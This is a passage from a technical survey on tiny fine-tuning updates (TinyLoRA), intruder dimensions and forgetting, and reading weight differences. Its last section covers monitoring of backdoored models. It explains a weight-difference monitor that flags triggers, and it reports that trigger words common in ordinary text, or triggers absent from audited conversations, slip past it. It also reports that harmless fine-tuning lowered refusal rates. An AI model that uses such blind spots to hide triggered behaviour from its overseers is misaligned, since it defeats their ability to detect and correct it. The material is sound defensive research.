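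Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, go further with TinyLoRA, which keeps the LoRA-XS formula but builds $R$ from fixed random matrices $P_1, \dots, P_u$:

$$R = v_1 P_1 + v_2 P_2 + \dots + v_u P_u$$

Training changes only the numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$, and many weight matrices can share them. TinyLoRA is therefore a version of the random-subspace experiment, restricted to the leading singular directions of each matrix.

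The next table gives parameter counts for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 196 weight matrices in its attention and feed-forward steps. The counts for the three adapters come from *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026), which tests TinyLoRA on ten models.

| Method | Trained parameters per matrix | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | $mn$ | 7.6 billion |
| LoRA, rank 32 | $32(m+n)$ | 81 million |
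| LoRA, rank 1 | $m+n$ | 2.5 million |
| LoRA-XS, rank 32 | 1,024 | about 200,000 |
| LoRA-XS, rank 1 | 1 | 196 |
| TinyLoRA, all matrices sharing | $u$, shared | $u$, which can be as low as 1 |

### Results with 13 parameters

Morris and colleagues trained the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 7,500 training examples. For reinforcement learning, they sampled four answers to each problem, rewarded those that exactly matched the correct result, and raised the probability of answers that scored above the average of the four. For supervised training, they used supplied solutions. They tried seven learning rates for each number of parameters and kept the best.

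| Trained parameters | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 parameters take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each. Training a single parameter with reinforcement learning improved accuracy by about four points. Supervised training worked best with at least a million parameters.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. In their results on harder tests, Morris and colleagues list the same model at 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% with 13 parameters, a gain of 3.6 points instead of 15. They took the untrained model's score from an earlier study, so differences in how the two studies ran the test may explain the discrepancy. The 15-point gain is therefore not a reliable measure of what training 13 parameters can add.

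The harder tests give stronger evidence. For these, Morris and colleagues trained the model on 8,523 difficult mathematics problems. MATH-500, AMC23 and AIME24 consist of competition problems, and the last column gives the average score across six tests, including GSM8K.

| Trained parameters | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
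| 13 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 76.6 | 57.5 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 78.0 | 60.0 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| 7.6 billion | 78.2 | 62.5 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

On average, training 13 parameters produced 66% of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87%. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

Larger models needed fewer trained parameters, which agrees with the older results on RoBERTa and BERT. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gained only 29% of the full improvement when 16 parameters were trained. Morris and colleagues suggest that models with trillions of parameters might need only a handful of trained parameters for many tasks, but this extrapolates far beyond the models they trained.

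### Why reinforcement learning might need fewer parameters

Morris and colleagues attribute the gap between the two training methods to how much information the model must absorb under each. A reward of zero or one carries at most one bit per attempt. Three passes through GSM8K's 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each problem per pass, therefore provide at most 90,000 bits of reward.

A supplied solution contains much more information, most of it irrelevant to getting the right answer. Suppose each solution has 100 tokens and the model predicts them moderately well, at two bits per token. The 7,500 solutions then contain 1.5 million bits, including the author's choice of words and the order of the steps. Supervised training penalises the model for every token it fails to predict, so a small update has to use its limited capacity to fit all of these details.

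Reinforcement learning also produces a lot of text, but only the reward distinguishes useful features from incidental ones. A phrase that doesn't affect whether an answer is correct will appear about equally often in good and bad attempts, so its effects on the update will tend to cancel out, while the effects of features that lead to correct answers will accumulate.

This hypothesis is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the two methods also used different training text. In reinforcement learning the model trained on its own answers, while in supervised training it imitated answers written by someone else.

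A later result suggests that the source of the training text may matter more than the number of bits in the feedback. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a teacher model with reinforcement learning and ordinary LoRA. A student with a TinyLoRA update then wrote its own answers, and the teacher gave feedback on every token, which carries far more information than one reward per answer. On mathematics problems, this method earned about 10% more reward than direct reinforcement learning with TinyLoRA over the same number of steps.

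### Does a tiny update teach anything new?

Thirteen 16-bit numbers hold 208 bits, enough for 26 characters of plain text. This is far too little to contain a method for solving word problems, so most of the ability must come from the pretrained weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already contains the necessary knowledge and that fine-tuning only has to change the style of its output, for example by making solutions longer.

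Such training may elicit existing abilities rather than teach new ones. Differences between model families support this. Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to reach the same performance, and Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, in which case some of the improvement could be better recall. Differences in architecture or other aspects of pretraining could also explain the gap.

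Kulkarni and colleagues found that training at most four parameters changed the accuracy of Llama 3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B on GSM8K and MATH-500 by only about two points. Llama and Mistral had room to improve, since LoRA at rank 32 raised their GSM8K accuracy by about 19 points. A random four-dimensional subspace apparently did not contain a useful change for these models.

The most direct evidence for elicitation comes from comparing sampling, where the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, with greedy decoding, where it always picks the most probable token. The table gives results for the pretrained version of Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning on a separate set of mathematics problems.

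| Trained parameters | GSM8K, sampled | GSM8K, greedy | MATH-500, sampled | MATH-500, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.9 | 88.0 | 43.5 | 64.0 |
| 4 | 73.3 | 86.9 | 51.0 | 63.9 |
| 16 | 79.7 | 88.7 | 58.3 | 68.6 |

Without fine-tuning, the model scored 88% on GSM8K with greedy decoding. Training sixteen parameters raised sampled accuracy by 15 points but greedy accuracy by less than one point, so it mainly made sampling more likely to produce the answers that greedy decoding already gave. This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning made Tülu 3.1 more likely to solve a problem within 16 attempts but less likely within 256.

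Greedy accuracy did improve in some other models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, training 16 parameters raised it from 69% to 83% on GSM8K. This doesn't imply that the model gained new knowledge. Kulkarni and colleagues also tuned a smaller mathematics model without gradients, by trying different parameter values, counting correct answers and using a statistical model to choose the next values. Tuning two parameters this way raised greedy accuracy from 42% to 69%, averaged over three runs, and a search over two numbers is unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic.

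The objection is therefore largely right, but it makes these results more relevant to oversight. If training a few bytes of parameters can bring out an ability, a test that doesn't find it is weak evidence that the model will lack it after light fine-tuning. These experiments covered mathematics, and dangerous abilities may be easier or harder to elicit.

### What small updates can guarantee

A short description of an update makes it possible to prove something about the model's accuracy on new problems. Suppose that we fix one update in advance and test it on $m$ random problems. The chance that its measured accuracy exceeds its true accuracy by more than $t$ is at most $e^{-2mt^2}$. An update that takes $C$ bits to describe is one of at most $2^C$ possibilities. The chance that any of them looks better than it is by more than $t$ is then at most $2^C e^{-2mt^2}$. Setting this equal to a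 small probability $\delta$ gives

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true accuracy is at most $t$ below the accuracy on the training problems, even though training fitted the update to those problems.

Zhu and colleagues extend this argument to models that sample their answers, which adds a few small terms. With 456,285 training problems, 64 answers to each and $\delta = 0.05$, an update of 6,000 bits would give a guarantee about 7.6 percentage points below the measured accuracy. For a rank-one LoRA with 2.5 million parameters at two bits each, the guarantee would be useless because it would be 219 points below the measured accuracy.

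They applied the method to Qwen3.5-4B in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. They also rounded each trained parameter to one of five values to shorten the description further. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above that of the original model and 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy of the fine-tuned model.

This guarantee rules out the possibility that the model only memorised its training problems, but it applies only to new problems from the same source and only to the score used in the calculation. A model could meet the guarantee in mathematics and still have become less honest or less willing to refuse harmful requests.

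### Which tasks need more capacity

Some tasks require a minimum number of trained parameters, whatever the training method. Ten thousand random seven-digit phone numbers contain about 232,500 bits, so storing them takes at least 14,500 parameters of 16 bits each. Pretraining cannot reduce this, because nothing in the model helps to predict a random number. New facts about the world are more predictable, but learning many of them will still take far more than 13 parameters.

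The form of the training answers can matter as much as the problems. In *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3 4B, an open model from Google, on GSM8K with supervised learning. They kept the problems the same but varied the reasoning before each final answer, and recorded the smallest LoRA that reached a fixed accuracy on the training problems.

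| Form of the training answers | LoRA parameters needed | Accuracy on new GSM8K problems |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 5.2 billion | 15% |
| Very short, mostly equations | 533 million | 45% |
| One or two sentences of reasoning | 3.9 million | 59% |
| The same, with four irrelevant steps inserted | 2.7 billion | 41% |
| Unrestricted reasoning from a larger Gemma model | 2.1 million | 67% |

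The largest trained-parameter count exceeds the size of the model because LoRA at full rank trains two large matrices for each original matrix. The accuracy column comes from separate training runs at full capacity.

A model trained on good explanations can solve a problem through small steps that it mostly knows already, while one trained only on final answers has to learn to do the whole calculation before writing anything. Among 14 forms of answer, those that needed fewer parameters generally led to better accuracy on new problems, with a rank correlation of 0.93. Prasad and colleagues' parameter counts are not comparable with the 207 that Aghajanyan and colleagues found for RoBERTa, because Prasad and colleagues used LoRA instead of random subspaces and set a different threshold.

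The results with 13 parameters therefore come from favourable conditions: a capable model, familiar kinds of problems, and training on the model's own reasoning. Morris and colleagues caution that the results may not extend to science or creative writing.

### Why few parameters can cause large changes

The number of trained parameters limits how many different updates training can choose from, but not how large each update is. In Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments, a single trained number controls a rank-two update to each of the 196 matrices of Qwen2.5-7B, and doubling that number doubles every update.

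The change in activations can also have many dimensions. In the earlier example, a single trained number rescales a whole weight matrix. If it makes every entry 1% larger, each output of the matrix changes by 1%, so the changes have the same effective dimension as the outputs. That could be 500, even though the developer trained only one parameter.

TinyLoRA is more restricted within a single matrix, since a rank-two update can add to the output along only two directions. But each of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-7B has two matrices that add to the hidden state. If these directions all differ, one trained number could directly add to the final hidden state along up to 112 directions. Indirect effects have no such limit, because later layers process the altered hidden states with their original weights and can turn a change along one direction into changes along many others.

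Conversely, training many parameters can produce a simple change. If a developer trains all 16.8 million entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix on a single token, the first step of plain gradient descent has rank one, because the gradient is the outer product of one error vector and one activation vector.

Morris et al. and Kulkarni et al. reported accuracy but not the dimension of the resulting changes in activations, so it is unknown how widely a 13-parameter update spreads through a model. To measure this, an overseer would have to run the same text through the model before and after training and compare the activations. The parameter count also can't replace inspecting the weights, because even a low-rank update can give a weight matrix new leading directions, called intruder dimensions.

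## How low-rank updates alter weights and cause forgetting

LoRA often adds intruder dimensions to a model's weight matrices, while full fine-tuning almost never does. Shrinking these dimensions after training restores some of what the model forgot, often with little loss of performance on the new task. Fully fine-tuned models also forget, so intruder dimensions are not the only cause of forgetting.

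A model forgets when fine-tuning makes it worse at something it could do before. Researchers usually measure this as a rise in loss on general text or a fall in accuracy on unrelated tests.

### Finding intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, detect intruder dimensions by comparing each weight matrix before and after training:

1. Compute the singular vectors of the original matrix and of the fine-tuned one.
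2. Take the ten fine-tuned singular vectors with the largest singular values.
3. For each, find its highest cosine similarity with any singular vector of the original matrix.
4. If even the highest similarity is below a threshold, such as 0.5, count the vector as an intruder dimension.

In a space with many dimensions, a vector can be nearly perpendicular to every direction in a complete orthogonal set. Its squared cosine similarities with those directions must add up to one. In two dimensions, at least one similarity must therefore be 0.71 or more, but in 4,096 dimensions they can all be as low as 1/64, or about 0.016. So an intruder dimension can be a new mixture of many old directions.

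Wang, Gu and Huang (2025), in *VeFA*, object that reordering a layer's hidden units changes the cosine similarities without changing the model's outputs. This criticism of the definition is fair, but fine-tuning starts from the original weights and usually moves them only slightly, so it is unlikely to reorder the units.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning at equal accuracy

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, full fine-tuning reached 87.5% accuracy and LoRA at rank 8 reached 87.0%. LoRA consistently produced intruder dimensions at ranks up to 16, while full fine-tuning produced almost none, even with similarity thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9.

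In LLaMA2-7B, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to 256. They disappeared at rank 2,048 in a model trained on mathematics, where LoRA closely resembled full fine-tuning. Models trained on code were a partial exception, because LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar numbers of intruder dimensions beyond the leading singular vectors.

A high LoRA rank does not guarantee that the update uses many directions. LoRA multiplies its update by $\alpha/r$, where $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a constant the developer chooses. With $\alpha = 2r$, a rank-768 update to RoBERTa had an effective rank above 100, but with $\alpha = 8$ it stayed below 50. The models with $\alpha = 8$ reached similar task accuracy but had more intruder dimensions at high ranks and forgot more.

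Higher learning rates also produced more intruders and more forgetting. Across RoBERTa training runs on MNLI, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the loss on pretraining text, but no significant correlation with task accuracy. For LLaMA2-7B, its correlation with forgetting was 0.59. These correlations alone can't show that intruders cause forgetting, because a high learning rate could cause both.

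### Shrinking the intruders

To test for a causal link, the researchers changed the size of the leading intruder in each fine-tuned matrix:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{tuned}} + (\lambda - 1)\,\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the intruder's singular value, and $u_i$ and $v_i$ are its output and input directions. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. The table gives percentage changes relative to the fine-tuned model. Forgetting is the rise in pretraining loss that fine-tuning caused.

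| Model and task | LoRA rank | Accuracy, $\lambda = 0.7$ | Forgetting, $\lambda = 0.7$ | Accuracy, $\lambda = 0.3$ | Forgetting, $\lambda = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.0 | −33.2 | −1.6 | −50.6 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B, mathematics | 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| LLaMA2-7B, code | 64 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −12.7 |

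As a control, the researchers shrank a neighbouring singular vector that came from the original RoBERTa model. This increased forgetting, so the benefit depended on which leading direction they shrank.

The intervention is good evidence that intruders cause some of the forgetting in LoRA models, but it does not show that they cause most of it, since the largest reduction in forgetting in these tests was 52%. The researchers shrank only one intruder per matrix, so others in the same matrices may account for some of the rest.

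### The strength at which a new direction emerges

Shuttleworth and colleagues noted that adding a random direction to a matrix should create an intruder if the addition is stronger than the matrix's largest singular value. Xie and Alanwar (2026) show in *The Intruder Threshold* that a weaker addition can be enough. Their formula for the threshold comes from a theorem in Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, the general-matrix counterpart of the spike threshold for covariance matrices.

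The square case shows where the formula comes from. Suppose that we add $\theta uv^\top$ to a $p \times p$ matrix $W$, where $u$ and $v$ are random directions of length one and $\theta$ is the strength of the update. Let $z$ be a singular value of the new matrix, with output direction $x$ and input direction $y$. Then

$$(W + \theta uv^\top)y = zx, \qquad (W + \theta uv^\top)^\top x = zy$$

In coordinates along the singular vectors of $W$, solving these equations for $x$ gives

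$$x_i = \theta\,\frac{z u_i (v^\top y) + \sigma_i v_i (u^\top x)}{z^2 - \sigma_i^2}$$

Now multiply by $u_i$ and sum over $i$. Because $u$ is random, each $u_i^2$ is $1/p$ on average, and the products $u_i v_i$ have random signs and nearly cancel. This leaves

$$u^\top x = \theta\,\varphi(z)\,(v^\top y), \qquad \varphi(z) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_i \frac{z}{z^2 - \sigma_i^2}$$

The same argument gives $v^\top y = \theta\,\varphi(z)\,(u^\top x)$. Both equations can hold only if $\theta\,\varphi(z) = 1$. Above the largest singular value of $W$, $\varphi(z)$ falls towards zero as $z$ grows. If $\theta$ is too small, $1/\theta$ exceeds every value $\varphi$ takes there, so no new leading singular value appears.

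For a matrix of any shape, Xie and Alanwar use

$$D(z) = \varphi(z)\left[c\,\varphi(z) + \frac{1-c}{z}\right], \qquad \bar\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D(z_0)}}, \qquad s^* = \frac{\bar\theta}{\gamma\,\sigma_1(AB)}$$

The terms are:

- $c$ is the smaller dimension of $W$ divided by the larger one. For a square matrix $c = 1$, so $\bar\theta = 1/\varphi(z_0)$.
- $z_0$ is a point slightly above the largest singular value of $W$.
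- $\bar\theta$ is the critical strength, which depends only on the original matrix.
- $\gamma = \alpha/r$ is LoRA's scale, and $\sigma_1(AB)$ is the largest singular value of the product of its two trained matrices.
- $s^*$ is how many times the trained update we would have to apply for a new direction to emerge. If $s^*$ is below 1, the model has already crossed the threshold.

For example, a large square matrix of independent random entries, scaled so that its singular values run from 0 to 2, has $\varphi(2) = 1$ and a critical strength of 1, half of its largest singular value. If $\gamma = 2$ and $\sigma_1(AB) = 0.75$, the trained update has a strength of 1.5, so $s^* = 1/1.5 \approx 0.67$. Above the threshold, an update of strength $\theta$ produces a new singular value of $\theta + 1/\theta$, and the squared overlap between the new output direction and $u$ is $1 - 1/\theta^2$.

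| Multiple of the trained update | Strength $\theta$ | Largest singular value | Squared overlap with $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.17 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 0.89 |

The simpler rule of Shuttleworth and colleagues would put the critical strength at 2 and miss the new direction in the trained model.

For a real matrix, $\varphi$ is infinite at the largest singular value, so researchers have to choose how far above it to place $z_0$. The law has no fitted parameters, but its threshold depends on this choice. Moving $z_0$ from 0.01% to 3% above the largest singular value changed a typical layer's threshold by a factor of 2.2 to 2.4 in the five decoder-only models without mixture-of-experts layers.

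### Testing the law

Xie and Alanwar trained 18 LoRA adapters on seven models, at ranks of 16 and 256. They applied each matrix's trained update at 25 strengths and recorded the first strength at which an intruder appeared. This gave 9,840 layer scans, almost two-thirds of which came from one model with 64 expert networks per layer. Their overall figures average the per-adapter results, so this model does not dominate them.

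| Prediction | Within a factor of two | Rank correlation across layers |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold law | 82% | 0.66 |
| One constant per adapter | 83% | none |
| Largest singular value of $W$ | 71% | 0.72 |
| Threshold law, combining two edges | 98% | 0.83 |

The constant in the second row is the median measured threshold of each adapter. It does slightly better than the law because thresholds within an adapter are similar. But finding the constant requires running the scans whose results it is supposed to predict, and it can't rank the layers. The law can identify which layers of a trained model contain intruders. Across the 14 adapters that had layers with and without intruders, its average AUROC was 0.89, compared with 0.5 for a constant.

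The law also gives the critical strength before training, but predicting whether a particular adapter will cross it requires estimating the strength of the trained update.

In its main form, the law ranks layers no better than the largest singular value, because a few isolated large singular values can make $z_0$ too high. Ignoring them makes the estimate too low, so Xie and Alanwar also tried the geometric mean of the two estimates. They chose the mean after seeing their own results, but it then predicted 99.7% of thresholds within a factor of two on six adapters that other people had trained.

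Real intruder dimensions usually appeared at strengths 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than predicted. Trained updates are not randomly oriented, and they contain several strong directions, any of which can cross the threshold first.

### From the threshold to forgetting

Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed nearly flat at low update strengths, then rose sharply. The table gives two examples.

| Adapter | Median measured threshold | Half strength | As trained | Twice | Four times |
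|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics, rank 256 | 1.74 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 13.7 | 15,562 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions, rank 16 | 3.80 | 6.6 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

Across 16 adapters, the scaling factor at which perplexity reached 1.5 times its original value had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the median measured threshold. Some of this correlation is automatic, because an update twice as large as another but otherwise identical reaches both points at half the scaling factor, whether or not intruders cause the damage.

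Xie and Alanwar avoided this problem by comparing adapters with the same total norm, one applied only to layers above their predicted thresholds and the other only to layers below. In Mistral-7B, the first raised perplexity from 4.9 to 9,340, while the second raised it to 39. However, this comparison is lopsided because 221 of the model's 224 matrices were above the threshold. Qwen2.5-7B was more balanced, with 143 matrices above and 53 below, and the perplexity increases were 4.2 and 2.7, respectively. Crossing the threshold therefore seems to matter, but much less than the Mistral result suggests.

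They also tested artificial updates of equal size on about 24 Qwen matrices. An update along one random direction created intruders in every matrix, at almost exactly the predicted strength. Spreading the update over 16 random directions tripled the strength needed to create intruders. An update along the leading directions of the original matrix created none.

The law also suggests that choosing a smaller $\alpha$ for each layer, so that its update stays below the threshold, can limit forgetting. On Mistral-7B at rank 256, where 91% of matrices had intruders, limiting updates to 70% of the critical strength reduced the rise in perplexity from 4.71 to 1.77 without lowering accuracy on school mathematics problems.

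Setting separate limits for each layer probably wasn't what helped, because using the same reduced $\alpha$ everywhere worked about equally well. Halving the learning rate worked better, reducing the rise to 1.12. On Qwen2.5-7B, which was already well below the threshold, the limits made almost no difference. The law's practical value is in showing which models need gentler training, and even then the method needs a calibration constant from an earlier training run.

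### Why full fine-tuning stays below the threshold

The threshold applies to an update's strength along a single direction, not to its total size. An update spread evenly over $k$ directions has $1/\sqrt{k}$ of its total norm along each one. In Xie and Alanwar's full fine-tuning runs, the participation ratio of the update was about 385 for Qwen2.5-7B and 345 for Llama-3.1-8B, whereas LoRA at rank 16 can use at most 16 directions.

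*Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a similar finding by Biderman and colleagues that capturing 90% of the variance in a full fine-tuning update requires 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter.

The strongest new direction in the fully fine-tuned models had a median strength of only 0.5% to 0.8% of the critical value. Spreading probably explains only part of this, since 385 equal directions would each have about a twentieth of the total norm. The updates were probably also smaller overall, since developers usually use lower learning rates for full fine-tuning. In the RoBERTa experiments of Shuttleworth and colleagues, the learning rate for LoRA at rank 8 was 15 times the rate for full fine-tuning.

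### Does LoRA forget less?

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA generally forgot less than full fine-tuning at equal accuracy, despite its intruder dimensions, but forgot more at high learning rates. The number of intruder dimensions is therefore more useful for comparing LoRA models with each other than for comparing them with fully fine-tuned models.

Whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning depends heavily on the learning rate. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, tried a range of rates on GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B. For every LoRA model, they found a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less, provided that fine-tuning used the same optimiser as pretraining. When they compared the methods only at the learning rate where each learned best, LoRA forgot less, as is usually reported. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic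 Overtraining* (2026) also reports less forgetting at lower rates in four models with about a billion parameters.

Other comparisons give mixed results on whether LoRA causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), the two methods taught Qwen2.5-1.5B almost the same number of new answers and caused similar forgetting. But *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a large advantage for LoRA in a model that matches images with text. After training on satellite images, full fine-tuning reached 97.2% accuracy but kept only 41.2% of the model's original accuracy on everyday objects, while LoRA reached 95.2% and kept 86.4%. Even at the lowest learning rate tested, full fine-tuning kept only 55%.

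Training on several tasks in turn can remove LoRA's advantage. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks, merging the LoRA update into the weights after each one. Intruder dimensions accumulated, and the LoRA models lost earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned model. *GAIN* (2026) reports average forgetting of 10.2% after LoRA training on eight domains, at a learning rate that caused almost no forgetting after one domain. However, *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the opposite on BERT, where forgetting was 0.6% for LoRA and 19.9% for full fine-tuning. LoRA's final average accuracy was also lower (59.5% compared with 64.5%), so it may have forgotten less partly because it learned less.

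### What equal task scores can hide

Two models can do about equally well on the task they were trained for but differ greatly elsewhere. Li, Lu and Liu (2026) compared six parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* On two coding tests, Llama-3.1-8B scored 37.0% and 54.8% when fine-tuned with LoRA, and 40.5% and 53.9% with PiSSA, a LoRA variant that starts from the leading singular directions of the original weight matrix. However, PiSSA increased the loss on general text four times as much as LoRA did.

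Restoring the leading group of original singular vectors did the most to undo the forgetting for all six methods, but it lowered the mathematics accuracy of the LoRA version of Llama by 27 percentage points. The directions responsible for forgetting can therefore also be necessary for the new skill.

A model without intruders can still be damaged. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fully fine-tuned two models on each of seven tasks and checked them on nine other tests. In 13 of the 14 resulting models, at least one score fell by three points or more. Training Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions reduced its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 93.0% to 1.1%. Averaging all the test scores would understate such failures, because improvements were more common than declines.

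Harmless training data also changed safety behaviour. After training on pronoun puzzles, Llama-3.2-3B refused 75.5% of harmful requests, down from 88.0%. After training on a question-answering dataset, Qwen3.5-4B refused 15.6% of harmless requests, up from 2.8%.

After any fine-tuning, an overseer should therefore repeat the original capability and safety tests and look at each score separately. If the original weights are available, counting intruder dimensions can help choose between LoRA models with similar task scores. The count can't replace the tests, because it misses damage from updates spread over many directions.

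## Reading and preserving fine-tuned behaviour in the weight difference

An overseer who has a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can subtract one set from the other and look for the strongest directions of change. These directions exposed the hidden behaviour in most tests on models with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the prompt contains a hidden cue, called a trigger. Safety training also leaves a strong low-rank component in the weights. Developers can reinforce or restore it, but there is little evidence that it affects only safety.

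### What the singular vectors mean

The weight difference of a matrix is $\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{original}}$. A search for intruder dimensions compares the singular vectors of the two whole matrices, whereas here we decompose the change itself:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top a)\,u_i$$

The second formula gives the change in the matrix's output for an incoming activation $a$. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains its terms. The right singular vector $v_i$ is an input pattern, and $v_i^\top a$ measures how strongly the activation matches it. The left singular vector $u_i$ is the direction that the matrix adds to its output when the pattern is present, and $\sigma_i$ is the gain.

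Take

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.8 & 0.08 \\ 2.4 & -0.06 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its singular values are 3 and 0.1. The first pair of vectors is $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $u_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the second is $v_2 = (0, 1)$ and $u_2 = (0.8, -0.6)$. For the activation (2, 5), the first pair adds (3.6, 4.8) to the output and the second adds only (0.4, −0.3).

The strongest few singular vector pairs may describe what training added, because the gradient sums contributions from every training token. If many examples call for the same change, their contributions add up to a large singular value, while incidental changes partly cancel. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) supports this in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After training on pictures of flowers, the leading singular vectors of the weight difference corresponded to concepts such as "alpine flowers".

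A large singular value does not guarantee a large effect, because the effect also depends on how much the incoming activations vary along $v_i$.

### Monitoring without labelled examples

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turn these directions into a monitor. It works as follows:

1. In each layer, take the two matrices that write to the hidden state, one at the end of the attention step and one at the end of the feed-forward step. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones.
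2. Keep the top 20 left singular vectors of each difference, which gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the model. For every token, compute the cosine similarity between the hidden state and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values.
4. Flag a new prompt if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

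The monitor needs neither the fine-tuning data nor an example of the behaviour, and its false-alarm rate falls as it processes more text. The $n$-th ordinary prompt sets a new maximum for a given direction with probability $1/n$, and a new minimum with the same probability. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after 256,000 prompts the rate is at most about 1%, provided that ordinary use does not change.

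Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on backdoored models that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They also tested whether it could flag questions about a topic that a model had been trained to forget.

| Model | Flagged by the end of the answer | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, trigger words that are common in ordinary text | 67% | 0.2% |
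| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Trained to forget Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Trained to forget hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
| Trained to block harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

The 67% result shows a weakness in the monitor, which had probably already recorded the effects of trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI" as normal because they also appeared in the ordinary conversations. The same kind of backdoor was much easier to detect with different trigger words.

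Principal component analysis of the activations did worse when triggers were rare. In one backdoored model, the top two principal directions separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data included 313 of them, but not when it included only 10. A single direction from the weight difference separated them cleanly, and this direction reflected the trigger rather than whether a request was harmful.

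### What the directions revealed in public models

Zhong and Raghunathan also examined the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and, for each direction, collected the ten conversations most similar to it and the ten least similar. A language model then described what these conversations had in common.

Mathematics or formulas appeared in 5.3% of Llama's descriptions, compared with 2.1% of Qwen's and 1.5% of OLMo's. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while Llama and OLMo had one or two each. Six of Qwen's directions were about politics, including Chinese political essays. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

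Separate tests supported some of these findings. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. OLMo's training data is public, and about 0.1% of the examples sampled from it concerned Midjourney. But political content made up about 2% to 4% of the examples and produced no direction labelled as political, so a missing direction is weak evidence that a topic was absent from training.

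The method also depends on the conversations an auditor collects. If none of them contains a backdoor's trigger, the descriptions will not mention the backdoor.

### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

The directions can be read without any conversations by translating them into words. Petrowitsch and colleagues multiplied each left singular vector by a matrix that estimates how later layers would carry it to the end of the model, then converted the result into a score for every token. The same procedure works for the difference between two models' activations on ordinary text, so they could compare the two approaches directly. They also tested *Diff Mining* (2026), which uses only the models' outputs to look for tokens whose scores increased with fine-tuning.

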